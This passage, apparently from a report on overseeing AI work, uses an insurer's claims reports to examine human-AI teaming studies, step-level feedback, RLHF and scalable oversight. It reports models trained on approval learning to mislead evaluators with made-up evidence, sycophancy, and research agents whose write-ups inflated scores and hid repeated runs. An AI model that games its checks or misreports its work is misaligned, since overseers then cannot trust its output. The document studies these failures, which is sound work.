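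This was good evidence that feedback on steps can help find right answers, but in more than a fifth of problems the solution whose steps scored best still had a wrong answer. An earlier study by Uesato and colleagues (2022), on simpler problems, found that feedback on steps, or a model imitating it, was needed to get the reasoning right, but that feedback on steps and feedback on answers led to similar rates of wrong answers.

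Later work found that scoring steps is hard. *ProcessBench* (Zheng et al., 2024) tested whether models could find the first mistake in solutions to mathematics problems. Models trained to score steps typically did poorly on problems harder than those they had learned from. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported in 2025 that it had tried step scoring for its R1 model and abandoned it, because steps were hard to define and to check, and the model could learn to get high scores without reasoning well. It relied mainly on checking final answers instead.

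Small doubts about individual steps also add up. If each step in an argument has an independent 1% chance of containing an error that the checker misses, a 50-step argument has only a 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, chance of containing no missed errors. A proof checker avoids this problem because it catches every invalid step.

### Testing the link

Records of the process are still useful when something goes wrong. Suppose the insurer learns that the AI has been using an out-of-date price list since March. If the insurer logged which documents the AI opened for each report, it can find and correct every affected report. Neither a spot check nor a full check would find those reports as reliably.

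The records can also show how much the method matters. Let c be the share of reports for which the AI followed the procedure, e₁ the error rate among those reports, and e₀ the error rate among the rest. The overall error rate is:

e = c × e₁ + (1 − c) × e₀

Suppose the AI follows the procedure for 9,000 of the insurer's 10,000 reports and gets 3% of them wrong, which is 270 errors. In the other 1,000, it skips a step, such as opening the photographs, and gets 23% wrong, which is 230 errors. If supervisors made it follow the procedure every time, and this lowered the error rate in those 1,000 reports to 3% as well, the total would fall from 500 errors to 300. This kind of supervision would not remove the remaining 300, because the AI makes those errors even when it follows the procedure.

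The insurer can estimate both rates by spot-checking the two groups of reports separately. If the rates are equal, the insurer has no evidence that following the procedure makes reports more accurate. Even a large difference could be misleading, because the AI may skip steps mainly on difficult claims, where it would have made more errors anyway. To test whether the procedure itself reduces errors, the insurer could enforce it on a randomly chosen half of new claims and compare the error rates of the two halves.

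## Does working with the AI give better results than either alone?

An insurer that chooses co-authorship hopes that the handler and the AI will make up for each other's weaknesses. Whether the pairing counts as a success depends on what the insurer compares it with. Suppose handlers alone get 800 of 10,000 reports seriously wrong, the AI alone gets 500 wrong, and the two together get 600 wrong. Together they get a quarter fewer reports wrong than the handlers alone, but 100 more than the AI alone.

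Researchers call it augmentation when a team beats the person alone, and synergy when it beats whichever of the two is better alone.

### What experiments find on average

A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 370 results from 106 experiments. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that, in this analysis, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone, whether person or AI, by 0.23 standard deviations. Compared with the better one alone, working together improved results by 0.46 standard deviations when the person was better, but lowered them by 0.54 when the AI was better.

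Most of those experiments used older systems that sort cases into categories. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract 1,955 results from 420 of them. Teams again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, and again did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.35 (95% interval 0.18 to 0.52). The two analyses share almost no studies, which makes their agreement more convincing. But the results varied widely between experiments, and the researchers checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage.

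Only 171 of the 1,955 results, about 9%, come from experiments that also tested the AI alone. The others can't show whether people working with the AI did better than the AI alone.

The test for synergy is slightly biased against teams. Even if a person, an AI and a team were all equally good, chance would make either the person or the AI score higher in any given experiment, and the test compares the team with the higher scorer. With 50 people or answers in each group, this would produce an apparent loss of about 0.08 standard deviations, much too small to explain the loss of 0.35. The analysis also counts both speed and accuracy, so some teams may have lost to the AI only because they took longer.

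### Doctors with and without a language model

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found that doctors with access to GPT-4 diagnosed hardly better than doctors without it. The study gave 50 physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases. Graders awarded points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, the final diagnosis and the next steps. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, and the adjusted difference of 2 percentage points could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone, prompted by the researchers, had a median score of 92% on the same cases.

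The researchers had refined their instructions to GPT-4 over several rounds, whereas seven of the 25 physicians with access to it had used such a model at most once before. The scoring may also have favoured the AI, because it gave points for full lists of evidence, which a model produces easily and a hurried doctor may cut short. The AI's estimated lead over the unaided physicians was 16 points, but this estimate is imprecise (95% interval 2 to 30) because the AI answered only six cases, three times each.

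Later studies of doctors look similar. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a second trial by Goh's group, on treatment rather than diagnosis. Physicians with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it, but took longer and didn't clearly outperform GPT-4 alone. *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy*, a meta-analysis covering 498 physicians, found that language models improved their accuracy by 0.20 standard deviations.

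*Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found only ten eligible studies of clinicians working with language models. In two of them, the models raised combined scores for diagnosis and treatment by an average of 4.9 percentage points. Two studies of diagnostic accuracy gave a 95% interval from a twelfth of the unaided rate to 33 times that rate, which is too wide to show whether the models helped or harmed accuracy. In studies that also tested the AI alone, the teams didn't always beat it. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) drew on 52 clinical studies of medical AI and concluded that teams rarely achieve full synergy.

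However, people and AI working together sometimes do better than either alone. *Human AI collaboration lifts diagnostic decisions* reports on a 2025 study in which physicians' input improved AI models' diagnoses of complex cases.

### Better models, same grades

If people add something of their own to an AI's work, a better AI should lead to better joint work. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) tested this with over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, who did tasks from their own fields, such as choosing a steel supplier or planning a cosmetics company's response to a viral complaint. Some worked without AI, and each of the others had one of 13 language models. Experienced professionals graded the results from 0 to 7.

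AI helped overall, and it raised the average grade from 3.52 to 4.34 on tasks that involved only analysis and writing. Each year of progress in the models also cut the time per task by about 8%, but the average grade stayed near 4.35 whether people had a small early model or one of the largest.

Merali then had 11 models do the same analysis and writing tasks alone. Their grades rose by 0.51 points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them, and the strongest averaged above 6. The weaker models scored about 3.3 to 3.7 alone, so people using them seemed to improve on the models' work. People using the strongest models scored well below the models alone, and Merali concludes that these users "actively degrade" the output.

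The evidence that the two trends differ is fairly strong. Among people with AI, a tenfold increase in training compute changed the grade by −0.03 points, with a 95% interval from −0.33 to 0.27, which excludes the 0.51 found for AI alone. In a separate calculation, grades rose by about 0.38 points for each year later a model was released, but this may only reflect the benefit of having any AI, because the calculation treats people without AI as if they had a model from November 2022.

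The very high grades are less certain because Merali had 109 AI-only answers, about ten per model. If these varied as much as the participants' work did, each model's average grade could be off by more than a point.

Even if the strongest models do deserve a 6, participants may never have seen answers that good, rather than seeing them and making them worse. They used a chat window and had to decide what to ask. Someone who asked only for ideas, or left out half of the instructions, never saw what the model would have written if given the whole task. This limitation would matter less for an insurer whose handlers start from a finished report.

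Recruitment may matter too. Most participants came from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for money. Merali screened out about 90% of applicants, and most of the rest reported at least three years' experience. But they averaged only 3.52 without AI, so many of them might not recognise an answer worth 6. Leading specialists might recognise such an answer more reliably.

The tasks took 26 minutes on average, and the instructions supplied nearly all the relevant facts, so participants had little to add. In contrast, a consultant who has worked with a client for years knows a lot that isn't in the brief.

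The pay rules explain only part of the result. Participants earned $15 for a grade of 2 to 4 and $30 for a grade of 5 to 7, so they gained nothing by turning a 5 into a 6. But the average grade was 4.35, below the $30 threshold. Pasting in a model's grade-6 answer unchanged would have been the quickest way to double their pay, so participants who missed the $30 presumably either never got such an answer or didn't realise how good it was. They may also have rewritten good text to make it look human, because work that seemed to come from a bot could receive a 0 or 1 and earn nothing.

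Comparing the participants' chats with what they submitted could help settle whether they spoiled good drafts or asked the AI for the wrong thing. An employer should discourage people from changing the drafts in the first case, and write the instructions for them in the second.

### Who goes first, and who takes which cases

Changing how people work with an AI can improve the results even when the AI stays the same. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues reused Goh and colleagues' cases and scoring with 70 clinicians. They instructed a version of GPT-4 to analyse each case, compare its analysis with the clinician's, and criticise both. Some clinicians saw the AI's analysis before giving their own, and the rest gave theirs first.

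| Who worked on the case | Average score |
|---|---|
| Clinician with conventional resources | 75% |
| Clinician first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then clinician | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Both arrangements produced much larger gains than the 2 points in Goh and colleagues' trial, although the AI alone scored about the same in both trials. Some of the gain for clinicians who answered first may come from taking a second look at the case, because the 75% is the average of their own initial answers. The 3-point difference between the two orders and the AI's small lead over the teams could both be chance.

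The order did affect the AI. In a sample of 58 cases, Everett and colleagues found that the AI's supposedly independent analysis contained all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 3% of the time when the AI went first and 48% of the time when the clinician did. An insurer that wants a second opinion from an AI should therefore get it before showing the AI the handler's notes. Otherwise the AI may repeat the handler's mistake, and the handler may take the agreement as confirmation.

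Another option is to divide the cases, so that a person handles some and the AI handles the rest. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) studied radiologists reading chest X-rays. Information about the patient's history improved the radiologists' assessments, but AI predictions didn't on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight, and also treated them as independent of their own reading, even though both came from the same image. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that, unless radiologists stop making these mistakes, most cases are best given to either a radiologist or the AI alone.

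Dividing the cases between the AI and people can produce fewer errors than either would alone, even if neither does better on any single case. In the earlier example of simple and storm claims, the AI gets 200 of 8,000 simple reports and 300 of 2,000 storm reports wrong, or 500 in total. Suppose handlers working alone get 6% of both kinds wrong, or 600 in total. If the AI writes the simple reports and handlers write the storm reports, 200 + 120 = 320 are wrong.

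The insurer has to know both error rates for each type of claim, which requires separate spot checks. If the cases don't fall into obvious categories, developers can train a model to pass on those that a person is likely to judge better. This approach is called learning to defer, and *ComplLLM* (2026) describes it as one of several ways to combine human and AI expertise. Vaccaro and colleagues also found more synergy when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but these experiments may have differed in other ways too.

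### Limiting AI to part of the task

ICML 2026, a large machine learning conference, had two policies on how reviewers could use language models. One banned them entirely, and the other let reviewers use them to understand papers and polish their reviews, but not to judge the papers. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) compared the two policies in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*. Of the 16,877 papers whose authors accepted either policy, they randomly moved 10% to the ban.

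The conference accepted 27.0% of the papers under the ban and 26.5% of those under the permissive policy, and their average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 out of 6. Reviews under the permissive policy were about 7% longer, and the senior reviewers who oversaw them rated them slightly higher. But when Kim and colleagues randomly assigned reviewers to the two policies and compared their reviews of the same papers, they found no difference in the senior reviewers' ratings.

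The trial randomly assigned reviewers to policies rather than to AI use, and many reviewers broke the rules. In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using a language model, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy admitted using one in a forbidden way. AI-detection software classified 48% of reviews as human-written under the ban and 35% under the permissive policy. This gap suggests that the policy changed the behaviour of only 13 reviewers in 100. If so, AI could have shifted those reviewers' scores by about half a point without the trial detecting it.

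Similar scores also don't show that reviewers were equally good at finding errors, because two groups can miss the same flaws. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier experiment at a major machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that researchers had inserted.

### The dispute over doctors

In an August 2026 essay in the medical journal JAMA, Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla argue that AI alone may soon outperform both doctors and doctor–AI teams at cognitive tasks such as taking a history, diagnosing, choosing tests and managing chronic disease. They expect AI to be ready to work autonomously in "some, maybe many" clinical workflows by 2030, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026).

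Emanuel and co-authors argue that AI already outperforms doctors on many such tasks. In one study they cite, OpenAI's o3 model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 physicians did so in 15.9% of the 302 cases they reviewed. Once AI is reliably better, they argue, a doctor who steps in will tend to make its decisions worse, as the 2024 meta-analysis suggests. They add that experts often override algorithms even after learning that the algorithms are more accurate, and that doctors who rely on AI may lose skills. They compare medicine to chess, where computers alone had surpassed the best teams of humans and computers by 2017.

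Three of the four have commercial interests in the field. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI primary-care company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and OpenAI. Emanuel is a venture partner at Oak HC/FT, a firm that invests in healthcare, according to The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI*.

In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji replies that doing better on measurable tasks doesn't necessarily make patients healthier. He cites a randomised trial in Kenyan clinics in which AI support improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but didn't reduce treatment failures. This is a good reason to measure patients' health directly. But the trial tested clinicians with AI support, so its result is at least as much evidence against doctor–AI teams as against AI alone.

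The American Medical Association insists physicians must stay in the loop. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* that he doesn't consider simply performing a diagnostic test to be the practice of medicine. Accuracy figures can't refute this view because it is about what medicine is for. Whyte also objected that some of the cited studies were simulations and that some contradict the essay's conclusions, according to IT之家's *《美国医学会杂志》一论文称AI已超越人类医生，引发行业反对* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Wired article. The essay acknowledges that most of the evidence comes from simulations.

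In *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, Wachter (2026) agrees that AI will often outperform doctors when someone has already assembled the relevant facts, but he thinks the essay neglects much of what patients value in a physician. He also published a response from Emanuel and Baker-Butler, who cite a study of 461 real patient visits. In that study, an AI questioned patients by online chat, and its treatment recommendations were better than those of physicians who had access to the AI's recommendations.

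That is stronger evidence than written cases provide, but Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* points out that the visits were virtual and mostly involved simple complaints, the AI made no recommendation in 21% of cases, and the judges weren't blinded. The physicians had access to the recommendations but may not have read them.

The first step of the JAMA argument seems stronger than the second. Everett and colleagues' teams scored within a few points of the AI alone, so involving a doctor needn't do much harm. But the teams didn't beat the AI, so people who want to keep doctors involved can't assume that a team will be more accurate. They can give other reasons. Two physicians, Parsons and Rodman, argue that clinicians must remain accountable for treatment decisions even where AI is better at diagnosis (reported in UVA Research News, *The Crucial Responsibilities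 Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI*, 2026).

### What a person has to add

A team can beat a stronger AI on the same case only if the person knows something the AI lacks and recognises when it applies. Suppose 100 of the AI's 500 bad reports are wrong because the AI didn't know something the policyholder had told the handler on the phone, such as that the kitchen tap had dripped for months. A handler who changes reports only when a call contradicts them might correct 80 and spoil 20 good ones, leaving 440 bad reports. Another handler who took the same calls but also rewrites whatever sounds doubtful might correct 100 and spoil 150, leaving 550 bad reports, more than the AI produced alone.

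Few of the experiments gave people any such advantage. In Goh and colleagues' study, physicians and GPT-4 read the same written cases, and in Merali's, participants and models got the same instructions. The results may therefore understate what people can contribute in their own jobs. But the handler's advantage would shrink if the insurer gave the AI transcripts of the phone calls.

### Why co-authorship leaves no independent check

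Even when co-authorship works well, nobody has checked the finished report independently. The handler's view of the leak comes partly from the AI's drafts, and the AI may have built on the handler's first guess, as GPT-4 seems to have done in Everett and colleagues' trial. Agreement between the handler and the AI is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

Suppose co-written reports contain 600 serious errors. A separate reader who catches 70% of them and introduces no new ones would leave 180. If the handlers reread their own reports and catch only 20%, because they have already accepted the rest, 480 would remain. The insurer would have to measure both rates, but it shouldn't assume that handlers rereading their own reports will catch as many errors as a new reader.

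To find out whether co-authorship helps, the insurer can have the AI alone write a second report on each of a random sample of the same claims. Careful readers then judge the two versions without knowing which is which. If working with a handler corrects 2% of reports and spoils 1%, the insurer would need about 2,350 claims to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. The readers could avoid most of the work by skipping every claim on which the two versions agree. But to find mistakes that both versions share, someone must assess some of the claims without seeing either report.

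## Can people check work they could not have done themselves?

People can sometimes check work they could not have done themselves. Few people could find the two prime factors of a 100-digit number, but anyone with a computer can check proposed factors by multiplying them together, and a proof checker can confirm a proof that its user could never have written. Much other work has no such test. Suppose an insurer's AI concludes that a house is cracking because of poor construction, which the policy excludes, rather than sinking ground, which it covers. A claims handler who isn't a structural engineer can't tell whether this is right, however long they spend on the AI's report.

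A reviewer who could not have done the work can still look for signs of quality, such as fluent writing, a reasonable length and a confident tone. These signs help only as long as they correlate with correctness. Suppose 70% of the AI's wrong reports on cracked houses contradict themselves, and none of the right ones do. A handler who rejects every self-contradictory report has a detection rate of 0.7 without knowing any engineering. If the next version of the AI reaches the same wrong conclusions without contradicting itself, its reports will look better, but the handler's detection rate will fall to zero.

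### Training on approval

Developers can cause such a change unintentionally. Many language models learn partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare a model's answers, and the developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict their ratings. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers with higher predicted ratings. If raters sometimes approve wrong answers, those ratings can rise either because the model makes fewer mistakes or because its mistakes are harder to notice.

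Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how well people could check the work of two models that were small by 2024 standards. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests on it. The evaluators didn't know whether the model they were judging had been trained with RLHF.

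| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | Wrong outputs approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' actual accuracy barely improved with training. Among outputs that were wrong both before and after training, the share that evaluators caught fell from about 70% to 52% for programs and from between 50% and 60% to about a third for questions, although evaluators spent at least as long on the later outputs. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being correct instead, the models misled evaluators far less often.

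After RLHF, the question-answering model's made-up evidence was more convincing and its answers had fewer contradictions. Generated programs became harder to read, and wrong ones could still pass the few simple tests that evaluators tended to write. One such program passed every test its evaluator tried but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the program generated before RLHF.

The evaluators may have lacked time more than ability. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (perhaps 3,800 words), which takes about 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. Evaluators with time to read the whole passage might have resisted the false arguments better. The reward for programs came from two simple tests, chosen to imitate how the students checked code, rather than from human ratings. The experiment is good evidence that training a model to pass a weak check can make that check less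 reliable, but the exact figures may not apply to current models or to reviewers who take more time.

The insurer could easily mistake this effect for an improvement in the AI. Suppose its reviewers approve every good report and miss 30% of the 500 bad ones, for an overall approval rate of 96.5%. The vendor then trains the AI on their approvals. If the AI still gets 500 reports wrong but the reviewers now miss 48% of them, the approval rate rises to 97.4%, and the number of bad reports sent out rises from 150 to 240. If the insurer assumed that its reviewers still missed only 30% of bad reports, it would conclude from the new approval rate that the AI's errors had fallen from 500 to about 370.

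*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF, over 80% of a model's responses received the top satisfaction rating. But in a test about marketplaces, the model used all four kinds of misleading language that the researchers measured more than it had before RLHF, including unverified claims and true statements chosen to mislead. This supports Wen and colleagues' explanation, but it doesn't replicate their result, because the paper doesn't report how many wrong answers people fail to catch.

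A small bias in the ratings can be enough to start the drift. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analysed why training on human preferences can make models agree with users who are wrong. Let p be the share of a model's answers that agree with a user's mistaken belief, r₁ the average reward for those answers and r₀ the average reward for the rest. A small amount of training, of strength β, then changes p by about:

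change in p = β × p(1 − p) × (r₁ − r₀)

The model agrees more often whenever r₁ is greater than r₀, so raters only have to prefer agreement slightly more often on average. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward. This could work well for a bias that developers already know about, but it wouldn't help with one they haven't noticed.

Approval may also be a poor record of what raters think. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people often answer rating questions without a settled opinion. When the researchers removed highly inconsistent raters from their data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. Random answers would tend to cancel out with enough raters, but they found that the inconsistency leaned in particular directions. But the change in verdicts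 doesn't prove that the remaining raters were right, since consistent people may also hold different values.

### Critics, debates and evidence

Researchers call methods scalable oversight if they let people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Most use additional AI systems. A critic is an AI that points out flaws in another AI's work, so that the reviewer only has to judge the criticisms. In a debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers and a person picks the winner, in the hope that a false argument is easier to refute than to defend. An evidence tool finds relevant sources and leaves the person to decide.

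All of these still require some knowledge from the reviewer. A critic might object that the cracks in the house are wider at the top, which suggests that the ground is sinking. The handler can confirm the difference in width from the photographs, but has to trust the critic about what it means.

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) describe the evidence on these methods as promising but mixed. They note that CriticGPT, OpenAI's AI critic, outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than it did alone. In other experiments, debate helped only when the debaters knew something the judge didn't.

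### Do assisted people catch more errors?

An assistant, like an AI's explanations, can raise people's average accuracy without helping them catch errors, so researchers have to look separately at the cases where the assistant is wrong.

Jain and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, did this with sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker rated 1,918 sentences and got 87.7% of them right. The researchers then focused on the 280 sentences it was least confident about, of which it got only 60.5% right. Different groups of people rated these sentences, each group seeing different parts of the fact-checker's output.

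People without help were right 69.3% of the time. Those who saw the fact-checker's search results and quotations from sources, but not its reasoning or verdict, were right 73.3% of the time. The improvement came mainly from sentences the fact-checker had rated correctly, where people's accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3%. Where it was wrong, their accuracy rose from 61.5% to 64.0%, which could easily be chance. Adding its reasoning and verdict helped people more when it was right but made them significantly less accurate when it was wrong. A one-round debate, in which people saw arguments for both verdicts, made no clear difference either way.

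Showing evidence therefore seems to have kept people from deferring to the fact-checker, but it didn't clearly help them find its mistakes. Of the nine kinds of help, only showing evidence significantly raised overall accuracy (p = 0.023), and one such result in nine comparisons could be due to chance.

The benefit of evidence also faded with practice. Accuracy over all the sentences was 89.3% when the AI's verdict was used where it was confident and a majority vote of unaided people decided the rest. It rose to 91.3% when the voters had evidence, but some of those voters had taken part before. In a later round, with more practised people voting unaided, the combined accuracy was 90.3%, and evidence no longer improved their ratings. Showing them the fact-checker's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made their ratings less accurate.

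Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, found a similar pattern on a wider range of questions, including expert science and spotting deception. On questions where the AI was least confident, they showed people its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, while the AI alone scored 37.7%, a difference of less than one question out of the 122 tested. People improved by 17.4 points on questions the AI got right and by 5.3 points on questions it got wrong, but only the first gain was statistically clear.

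Xu and colleagues also tried splitting questions into smaller parts and asking people about the parts where the AI was unsure. This helped with long documents and factual searches but not with deception, possibly because the parts covered a conversation's topic rather than whether the AI in it was being honest. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of all the questions, so even a perfect method of choosing between their unaided answers could have raised the AI's accuracy by only about nine percentage points.

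People who investigate an AI's wrong answers may become more confident in them. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, told participants that an AI was right most of the time but not always. In one of their two studies, people researched the AI's answers online, some with guidance from the AI. With or without that guidance, they became more confident in its answers, including the wrong ones. In the other study, reading arguments for both possible answers improved people's accuracy when the AI was wrong, but not overall.

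Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment with a more hopeful result, in which people using an AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. They think some of the gain may have come from people answering the questions they knew and accepting the AI's answers to the rest. This strategy is sensible, but its success is little evidence that people can check answers they don't know, and it adds less as AI correctly answers more of the questions people can.

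The results are better in some other fields. A default judgment is a court's ruling against someone who hasn't responded to a lawsuit, and a reviewer has to check that a request for one meets certain legal requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), unaided people did worse than the AI on every requirement, but people with the AI generally did better than either alone. They caught most of the AI's mistakes, though they sometimes followed a wrong recommendation on a requirement that unaided people had judged correctly. One possible reason for the improvement is that people can compare a filing with a stated requirement even if they couldn't have reviewed the whole request as well as the AI did.

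People also don't always act on the errors they notice. *EduPanel* (2026) tested whether experts could tell when an AI judge of teaching videos was wrong. They caught 44% of planted errors and objected to 10% of correct outputs. But they revised their own ratings only 21% of the time after seeing a planted error, hardly more than the 17% after seeing a correct output. If the insurer's reviewers flagged reports at the same rates and changed everything they flagged, they would fix 220 of the 500 bad reports and might spoil 950 good ones.

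### Judging research

Research proposals are especially hard to check because nobody yet knows how the research will turn out. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether AI models can at least predict how experienced AI safety researchers will judge a proposal. Ten researchers used a five-point scale to score 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test consists of 92 pairs of proposals where one researcher was strongly confident and had scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other.

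Other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Fable 5, matched the label 60% of the time, with a margin of error of about ten points because there were only 92 pairs. Nearly all the other models were close to the 50% expected from guessing. The human figure is also approximate. Another calculation gives 83% but covers only 50 of the pairs.

Baig and colleagues found that, across all levels of confidence, researchers agreed only 53% of the time before discussion and 49% afterwards, so discussion by itself didn't help. Agreement reached 68% only among judgements that researchers still held with strong confidence after discussion. Those are the easier cases, and the figure rests on 65 comparisons.

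Suppose every pair does have a better proposal, and each researcher picks it with probability q, independently of the others. Two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

Agreement of 77% then implies that q is about 0.87, while agreement of 53% implies about 0.62. But researchers with the same training may make the same mistakes, so they could agree often and still be wrong. Only carrying out the proposals would show which lead to good research.

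Experts judged ideas from a language model to be more novel than ideas from human experts. In a later Stanford study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers each carried out a randomly assigned idea, and reviewers judged the results. Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ones on every measure. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the AI ideas' score for expected effectiveness fell from 6.00 to 4.13, while the human ideas' score fell from 4.83 to 4.78.

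The AI ideas looked more effective than the human ones as proposals, but slightly less effective once the work was done. The final difference isn't statistically clear, so the study doesn't establish that the human ideas were better. But it does show that the experts' first impressions favoured the AI ideas too much. Reviewers of proposals have to guess the experimental results that reviewers of finished projects can see.

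More recent proposals seem to have the same weakness. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), experts made blind comparisons between AI proposals and papers that human researchers went on to publish. The AI proposals were closest to the human work in presentation and furthest behind in expected success. A reviewer who relies on presentation would therefore miss much of the difference.

Training a model on past decisions might produce a better judge. In *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) found that eleven leading models barely beat chance at judging management research pitches, but models trained on journals' publication decisions did much better. Such a model could save editors time, but a journal's decision is also a form of approval, so the model may learn to favour whatever impresses editors, including things that don't make research better.

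### Outside tests and inside knowledge

An objective test can reveal problems that a well-written account hides. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which two models tried to invent a new way of training AI. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. The researchers compared the gains with those from a recent human method that the models hadn't seen.

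GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain after the researchers adjusted for its slower training and excluded improvements that didn't count. Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance. Both models' write-ups made the results sound better than they were. The models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances at a lucky score. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average even if the method improves nothing. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them at all.

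Someone who read only the write-ups could have believed that both projects had succeeded. The researchers could tell otherwise because they had the scores, the models' working records and a known method for comparison. They still had to check each result closely, because the models had inflated some of the scores too.

When no single score measures quality, people who already know the problem well can be the best judges. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave AI agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers. The researchers who had written those papers then reviewed the agents' papers as if for a leading conference. They gave one a 2 out of 6 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

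The authors had spent months on the same questions, so they could see which experiments were badly chosen and which claims were too strong. For example, one agent tried a few ways of getting a useful signal from inside a model, failed, and concluded that no such signal existed. Conference reviewers usually have only a few hours and may know less about the topic. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which the AI conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun.

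The authors knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches. The papers also had obvious faults, such as exceeding the conference's page limit, so rejecting them didn't require rare expertise. AI reviewers found many of the same problems, and the agents' own reviews never recommended acceptance. But the reviews listed the most serious flaws alongside many minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Because both papers were bad, we can't tell whether these AI reviewers would have recognised a good one.

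The insurer could have a structural engineer assess a random sample of the cracked-house claims without seeing the AI's reports. It could also measure some of the cracks with gauges for a year, since cracks from sinking ground often keep growing. The insurer could use the results to find out how often the AI is wrong and whether the handlers object more often to its wrong reports than to its right ones, although neither check would make the handlers better at engineering.

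## When is checking cheaper than doing the work?

A structural engineer could check every AI report on a cracked house. But if checking a report took the engineer as long as writing one, the insurer would save nothing by using the AI. Using AI pays when

G + C + e·s·R + e(1 − s)·L < W + h·L

On the left, G is the cost of generating an item, C is the cost of checking it, R is the cost of fixing an error the reviewer catches, and L is the loss from an error the reviewer misses. On the right, W is the cost of doing the work by hand, and h is the share of handmade items that go out with errors. The formula assumes that reviewers don't spoil good work. If they do, the left side needs another term, (1 − e)f·L.

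Leaving aside generation costs and losses for now, suppose a handler takes 60 minutes to write a report by hand. If checking an AI report takes 20 minutes, 20% of the reports are wrong, and reviewers catch 70% of the wrong ones and rewrite them in 60 minutes each, the average report takes 20 + 0.2 × 0.7 × 60 = 28.4 minutes, less than half the time it takes by hand. But if checking takes 45 minutes and 40% of the reports are wrong, the average is 45 + 0.4 × 0.7 × 60 = 61.8 minutes, and the insurer would do slightly better without the AI.

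Checking accounts for 25 of the 33.4 extra minutes, because the insurer has every report checked but repairs only the errors that reviewers catch.

Counting only time also makes careless reviewers look efficient. A reviewer who spends 20 minutes on each report and catches nothing spends no time on repairs, so the average time per report falls from 28.4 minutes to 20.

### Adding the loss from escaped errors

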